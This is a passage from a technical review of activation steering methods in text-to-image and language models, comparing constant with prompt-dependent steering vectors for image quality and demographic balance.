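A method can also adapt to the images without reading the prompt. In *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Korada, Lolla and Biswas first generate 2,000 images from one prompt. They train a small network to predict the finished image's CLIP embedding from the bottleneck activations, then cluster these predictions without naming any attribute. For faces, the two main clusters correspond to men and women.

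During generation, the method estimates what share P_j of the current batch belongs to each cluster j and compares it with a target share U_j:

KL = Σ P_j · ln(P_j / U_j)

It then moves each image's bottleneck activations in the direction that reduces this value fastest. For a batch with 22% men and a target of 50%, the value is 0.166. It falls to 0.007 at 44% and to zero at 50%, where the steering stops. The direction and strength of the steering therefore depend on the images being generated, including the other images in the batch.

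This automatic adjustment could undo attributes that the prompt specifies. A batch for "a male doctor" would look extremely skewed, and nothing in the formula would protect the word "male". If the batch contained only one image, the method would push that image towards the middle between the clusters, since there would be no second image to balance it.

With two clusters, Fairness Discrepancy for gender fell from 0.317 to 0.009 on images of faces. With more clusters, it fell from 0.387 to 0.237 for race and from 0.488 to 0.272 for age, but image quality worsened from 72.4 to 87.1 on a measure where lower is better. Clusters from "a photo of a person" also reduced the gender deviation for occupations, from 0.86 to 0.06 for librarians and from 0.78 to 0.18 for doctors, but only from 0.58 to 0.22 for analysts. These prompts are also short, and for vaguer ones Korada and colleagues give only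 small examples. With "a peaceful moment", for instance, the number of scenes without people fell from 20 to 16 out of 32 images.

### Generated vectors in language models

Research on language models offers a cleaner comparison of fixed and prompt-dependent steering vectors. *HyperSteer* trains a second network to read an instruction, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and generate a steering vector for it. One version reads only the instruction, so for a given instruction it produces the same vector for every user prompt. Another also reads the text of the user's prompt, and a third reads the activations that the prompt produces in the steered model.

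The table shows results for training-set instructions paired with new user prompts. A judge model rated how well each answer followed the prompt, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The combined score runs from 0 to 2.

| What the network reads | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.512 | 0.751 |
| Instruction and text of the prompt | 0.547 | 0.842 |
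| Instruction and activations for the prompt | 0.742 | 1.091 |

Access to the activations raised the score by 45% in both models. For instructions that the network had not seen in training, the gains were 63% and 48%. Access to the text alone raised the score by only 7% and 12% on instructions seen in training, so making the vector depend on the prompt does not guarantee a large improvement. The third version also has extra layers for reading the activations, which may explain some of its lead.

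The size of the gain is surprising because the generated vectors for any one instruction were closely aligned. Perhaps the network mainly adjusts their length, which cosine similarity doesn't measure. Small differences in direction could also matter.

Generating vectors takes a lot of setup because the second network starts as a copy of the steered model and the full training set contains about 16,000 instructions. Writing the instruction into the prompt worked about as well, scoring 0.731 and 1.075. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) groups HyperSteer with FLAS, a later method that learns how activations should move for a given concept.

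A much smaller network can be enough when the desired behaviour itself depends on the input. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, worked with a model that answers questions about images. A safe reply to a request for help with a crime is a refusal, while a safe reply to a question about money may be a suggestion to consult an expert. For each training example x, they wrote a suitable pair of desired and undesired answers and recorded the difference in activations, z_x. A two-layer network g then learned to predict this difference from the activations h_x that the question produces:

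minimise the average of ‖z_x − g(h_x)‖²

The network can outperform the ordinary mean-difference vector to the extent that h_x indicates which kind of change the question needs. Parekh and colleagues report that the network reduced both harmful answers and invented details more than the mean vector did. In their work, refusing to answer and referring the user to an expert are different goals, whereas gender balancing involves the same two attributes in every scene.

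When the goal is the same for every prompt, a vector made for one prompt can do worse than an average. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) tested vectors meant to make the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 answer in German. For each of 30 prompts, an optimiser found a string of text that produced this behaviour, and the resulting change in activations served as a steering vector. The model answered in German 63% of the time with each prompt's own vector and 80% of the time with the average of all 30. At half the strength, the figures were 50% and 67%. Each difference amounts to only five prompts, but averaging may have helped by removing accidental features of the individual prompts and strings.

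## Constant vectors that do work on complex prompts

Meral and colleagues adjusted constant vectors until an image model's output resembled that of a better-trained version. The same vectors improved images for very different prompts, such as one for an inscribed stone tablet in a forest and another for a yellow skateboard and an orange computer mouse. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that constant vectors generally fail on complex prompts.

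### Replacing a tuned model with constants

Developers often improve a trained image generator with reinforcement learning. The model generates images, an automatic scorer rates them, and training changes the weights so that high-scoring images become more likely. Meral and colleagues used six models that other researchers had tuned this way, four based on SD3.5 Medium and two on FLUX.1-dev. Two of the scorers, PickScore and HPSv2.1, predict which images people prefer. A third compares the words in the image with those requested in the prompt, and a fourth, GenEval, checks composition, such as whether the right objects appear in the right colours.

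Different prompts ask for different words and objects, so one might expect the tuned models to need changes that depend on the prompt. Their weight updates can produce such changes. Five of the six models use LoRA, which adds a compact update ΔW to a layer's weights W. The layer then turns an input x into

Wx + ΔWx

The second term differs between tokens and between prompts. To find out how much this variation matters, Meral and colleagues froze the original model's weights and added constant vectors after the transformer blocks. SD3.5 Medium has 47 block outputs across its image and text streams, each with 1,536 numbers per token. Each output gets separate vectors for the two guidance passes and for the early and late steps, which makes 188 vectors, or 288,768 numbers. The LoRA has 18.8 million numbers, about 65 times as many.

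To fit the vectors s, they generated images with the tuned model and added noise to them. They then adjusted s so that the steered original model and the tuned model predicted similar velocities from the same noisy image x:

s* = argmin over s of the average of ‖v_original(x, c; s) − v_tuned(x, c)‖²

Here c encodes the prompt, or an empty prompt for the unprompted pass. The fit does not use the scorer. For text rendering, 64 different training prompts were enough.

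The table shows how much of each tuned model's improvement the vectors reproduced on new prompts. For comparison, it includes vectors that Meral and colleagues obtained by averaging.

| Original model | Reward used in tuning | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Medium | PickScore | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5 Medium | PickScore, without a penalty for moving away from the original model | 70.8% | 95.2% |
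| SD3.5 Medium | Text rendering | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5 Medium | Composition (GenEval) | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | 79.0% | 96.3% |

On two video models, the fitted vectors reproduced 89.8% and 111.9% of the improvement.

The gains behind these shares were large. The original SD3.5 Medium rendered the requested text exactly in 21.4% of images, the tuned model in 62.9% and the steered original in 60.2%. For composition, the success rates were 66.1%, 94.0% and 93.0%, respectively. On composition prompts that the original model had failed with three other starting noises, steering raised its success rate from 14.9% to about 78%, compared with 79% for the tuned model.

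Meral and colleagues tested whether a constant vector simply gives every picture a more attractive look. They adjusted the original images' colours and tones to match those of the PickScore-tuned model. This adjustment reproduced only 8% of the improvement. Random vectors of the same lengths as the fitted ones made the images much worse.

The prompts are complex in different ways. The text-rendering prompts are often long and describe a whole scene, while the GenEval prompts are short but can specify colours and combine several objects. None of the tests measures whether the vectors can change one person in a picture without changing another.

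### Comparison with input-dependent changes

The full LoRA is both larger than the constant vectors and input-dependent, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effects of these differences. Meral and colleagues therefore fitted a much smaller LoRA, with as many parameters as the constant vectors, to the same images. This LoRA added two fixed directions at each layer it modified, with strengths that depended on the input.

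On the image models, the small LoRA and the constant vectors did not detectably differ. Both reproduced 90.8% of the PickScore improvement in SD3.5 Medium. On text rendering, the small LoRA reached 97.0% and the vectors 94.4%. On composition, the LoRA reached 93.4% and the vectors 95.9%. Letting the strength vary with the input therefore brought no clear benefit at this size. A fitted LoRA with 18.8 million parameters raised PickScore by 1.57 points, slightly more than the vectors' 1.47, while the tuned model raised it by 1.61.

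Meral and colleagues also trained constant vectors directly by reinforcement learning, without a tuned model to imitate. These vectors achieved 103.6% of the tuned models' improvement on PickScore and 104.6% on text rendering. The earlier shortfall of 5% to 10% on these two tests therefore came from how the vectors were fitted, not from their being constant. In a study with 25 raters, images made with the vectors did about as well as the tuned models' images and won 62% to 65% of comparisons with the original model's images.

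### Why fitting works better than averaging

Meral and colleagues computed the averaged vectors by running the tuned and original models on the same noisy images, subtracting the original model's activations from the tuned model's, and averaging the differences over tokens, prompts and steps. This average minimises squared error but may not have the best effect on the image.

Suppose the tuned model writes "OPEN" by changing two activation numbers by (0.1, 2) and "EXIT" by changing them by (0.1, −2). The average change is (0.1, 0), which loses the part that distinguishes the words. If the original model can already write both words whenever the first number rises by 1, the vector (1, 0) works for both prompts, although it resembles neither of the tuned model's changes. Fitting a vector to the output can therefore find a solution that averaging those changes would miss.

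The real results show a similar pattern. Averaging did worst on text rendering and composition, where the desired result depends most on the prompt. In another test, Meral and colleagues averaged the LoRA's own changes at each block. This average removed 62.5% of the squared difference in velocity between the original and tuned models for PickScore, but only 30.8% for text rendering, which suggests that more of the LoRA's change for text rendering varied with the input.

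For PickScore, the averaged vectors had roughly the right direction but were too short. Rescaling them to the lengths of the fitted vectors raised their share of the improvement from 61% to 79%. For text rendering, rescaling only raised the share from 21.5% to 58%, so the direction was also a problem. When Meral and colleagues removed the part of the fitted vectors that lay along the averaged ones, the remainder kept 96% of the fitted vectors' effect on text rendering.

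More than one set of vectors can work for text rendering. Two fits, one starting from the averaged vectors and the other from zero, improved the images almost equally, although the cosine similarity between them was only 0.33. The vectors also don't have to reproduce the tuned model's velocities closely. Those for text rendering achieved 94.4% of the tuned model's improvement but removed only 68.9% of the squared difference in velocity.

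Language models show the same contrast. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained one constant vector per layer for each of 17 tasks in 18 models. Average accuracy rose from 0.620 to 0.746, compared with 0.745 for a LoRA. They also scored how well the models followed nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language. The trained vectors scored 0.68, while the best of three kinds of vector extracted from activations scored 0.17. The difference was largest for tasks such as copying the input or returning its last word (0.87 against 0.10), where the correct answer is different for every input.

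Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* that constant vectors trained by reinforcement learning could recover the gains of fine-tuning on mathematical problems. The unreliable language-model vectors that Tan's and Braun's teams studied were all mean differences, so their failures don't show that a trained constant vector would fail on the same questions.

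Even a good vector needs the right strength. Gröger and colleagues found that their vectors typically kept at least 90% of their effect when scaled to between 0.80 and 1.34 times the trained strength, or when rotated by up to 34°. They lost more than half of their effect beyond 1.86 times the trained strength. For rotation towards another trait's vector, the tolerance fell to 13°.

### How a constant becomes specific to the prompt

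The fitted vectors contain no information about the current prompt, so the frozen network has to supply it. SD3.5 Medium does this largely through joint attention, in which each image position attends to both text tokens and other image tokens.

Every token has a key, which determines how much weight it receives, and a value, which is the information it supplies. An image position has a query q, and a token with key k receives weight in proportion to exp(q · k / √d), where d is the length of the key. Let m be the share of an image position's total weight that goes to text. If steering shifts every text key by δ_key and every text value by δ_val, the share becomes m′:

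m′ / (1 − m′) = m / (1 − m) · exp(q · δ_key / √d)

The output at that position then changes by

(m′ − m) · (text average − image average) + m′ · δ_val

The two averages are the weighted averages of the text values and of the image values before steering. Suppose text has a share of 0.30 at an image position. The odds for text are then 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. If the exponential factor is 2, the odds double to 0.86 and the share rises to 0.86 / 1.86 = 0.46.

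In the table, all three positions start with a share of 0.30 and an image average of (0.4, 1.5), and δ_val is (0.1, 0.1).

| Image position | Text average | Factor | New text share | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, prompt asks for "OPEN" | (2.0, 0.5) | 2 | 0.46 | (0.30, −0.12) |
| Sign, prompt asks for "EXIT" | (0.4, 2.5) | 2 | 0.46 | (0.05, 0.21) |
| Wall behind the "OPEN" sign | (2.0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.30 | (0.03, 0.03) |

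The shift in the keys and values is the same in every row. On the two signs, it makes the image draw more on the text, which contains different words. The wall's query doesn't respond to the key shift, so its output barely changes. Later layers can then amplify these differences. In practice, SD3.5 Medium normalises activations before it computes keys and values, so the same added vector can shift the keys of different tokens by different amounts.

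In pure cross-attention, each image position draws only on text, so the text share is always 1 and can't change in this way. Shifting all the keys equally multiplies every token's weight by the same factor, which cancels out. If three words have weights in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, doubling them gives 12 : 6 : 2, and each word keeps the same share. Shifting all the values equally adds the same vector at every position, as *CASteer* does when it steers the cross-attention output. Any prompt-specific effect must then arise in later layers.

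Meral and colleagues tested this prediction in Wan2.1, a video model with cross-attention. Adding a constant only to the input used to compute the keys recovered about 1% of the improvement. Adding a constant to the whole text input, which also shifts the values, recovered 95%. Constant vectors can therefore work in models with cross-attention, but not through the keys alone.

To test the explanation for SD3.5 Medium, they generated images with the fitted vectors but had the image positions attend to text keys and values from the unsteered model. The vectors then kept only 20.5% of their improvement in text rendering and 10.5% in PickScore. With the same change, the tuned models kept 26.4% and 24.5% of theirs. Undoing the changes in what text tokens draw from the image left at least 84.4% of the improvement in all four cases.

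They then took the model tuned for text rendering and replaced its text keys and values with those of the original model steered with the text-rendering vectors. The tuned model kept 95.2% of its improvement. With keys and values from the PickScore vectors it kept only 44.0%, so the vectors do more than increase the model's attention to text in general.

Most of the effect came from the early steps and the pass with the prompt. Using only the vectors for that pass worked slightly better than using the full set. The vectors for the two passes point in similar directions, and guidance subtracts one from the other, so leaving out the vectors for the unprompted pass has much the same effect as increasing the steering strength.

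### Subjects the original model cannot draw

Constant vectors worked less well when the subject was new to the original model. DreamBooth is a fine-tuning method that teaches a model a new subject from a few pictures. Meral and colleagues invented six people, trained a DreamBooth LoRA for each, and fitted constant vectors to the results. The vectors reproduced 68% to 83% of the gain in facial similarity, compared with 81% to 91% for a LoRA of the same size. The images matched the person's general appearance but often showed someone else. For four publicly available DreamBooth models, the vectors reached 73% to 95%, compared with 94% to 100% for the same-size LoRA. The vectors tended to miss details such as the painted face of a toy cat.

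Gröger and colleagues found a related limit when they tested a language model at different stages of training. After 9 billion tokens of text, a LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while constant vectors worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the two methods did about equally well. Constant vectors apparently work best when they only have to bring out an ability the model already has.

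Gender balance should meet that condition, at least for common occupations, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 almost always drew the gender stated in the prompt in Kim and colleagues' tests.

### Fitted vectors for gender and race

The vectors of Meral and colleagues improve images in general and don't switch a demographic attribute. For text rendering and composition, the prompt already describes what the vectors should improve, whereas a prompt for "a nurse" contains no word for the missing gender. Reaching parity also requires a more reliable edit than raising an average score does.

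Better images may also be less varied. The PickScore vectors and the tuned model both reduced the variety among images from the same prompt to 52% of its original level. Meral and colleagues didn't measure gender balance, but a vector that reduces variety could easily make it worse.

FairFlow, a method from Chen and colleagues, provides more direct evidence. It uses fitted vectors for gender and race in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Chen and colleagues ran each model on pairs of prompts with the same occupation but a different gender or race. They then adjusted the vectors so that steering the model on the first prompt produced activations and velocities like those from the second, and they penalized long vectors. The vectors act on image tokens in only four layers of FLUX.1-dev and six of Stable Diffusion 3, early in denoising. The stored vectors are the same for every prompt,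 but the method rescales each steered activation to its original length, so the net shift varies somewhat.

Chen and colleagues fitted the vectors on 30 occupations and tested them on 100 others. In the short-prompt test that they also used for Fair Diffusion, the results for gender were:

| Method | Gender gap, FLUX.1-dev | Gender gap, Stable Diffusion 3 | Image quality, Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
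| Unsteered | 0.458 | 0.444 | 0.749 |
| Unfitted difference vectors | not tested | 0.455 | 0.749 |
| Fitted vectors | 0.200 | 0.202 | 0.739 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.378 | 0.176 | 0.484 |

The fitted vectors more than halved the gap in both models and hardly affected image quality. Vectors taken directly from the difference in activations had no measurable benefit. This matches the contrast Meral and colleagues found, although the unfitted vectors may have been too weak. Chen and colleagues don't report trying them at other strengths, and the unchanged image quality suggests that these vectors had very little effect.

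Much of the remaining gap of 0.20 may come from the small number of images per prompt. With six images, choosing each image's gender by a fair coin would leave an average gap of 0.156 even if every edit worked perfectly. If Chen and colleagues picked the gender at random and averaged the score over prompts, the fitted vectors came close to the best possible result.

The measurements also suggest how a vector can influence gender when the prompt leaves it open. For a neutral occupation prompt in Stable Diffusion 3, the text tokens soon became more similar to those of the prompt's stereotyped version than to those of the opposite version. Steering only the image tokens reversed this, so the text tokens can pick up information about gender that was not in the prompt.

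On the 50 complex scenes, the fitted vectors still improved gender balance in both models and kept image quality close to the original. This result and the long-prompt results of Gaintseva and colleagues are the most direct evidence that constant vectors can balance gender in whole scenes, although Chen and colleagues again report their results only in a plot, without numbers. Nobody seems to have tested the vectors from Chen's or Meral's team on HBE, the benchmark on which Fair Diffusion had little effect.

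For prompts with several people, *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* (2024) takes an approach similar to Lee and Kim's, adding a learned constant vector only to the text tokens that name the subject.

A harder test would use a model that reinforcement learning has already tuned for demographic balance. *HoloFair* (2026) describes such a method, Fair-GRPO. It generates N images for a prompt, counts how many belong to each group k, and gives an image from that group the reward

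r = ln((N − N_k + ε) / (N_k + ε))

where N_k is the count and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If eight of ten images show men, each image of a woman earns about 1.39 and each image of a man about −1.39. For nurses, the same rule would usually reward men.

Researchers could fit constant vectors to this tuned model and test them on HBE, though nobody seems to have tried this. Without a coin flip to choose the direction, the frozen network would have to turn the same vectors into opposite changes, with more men among the nurses and more women among the pilots.
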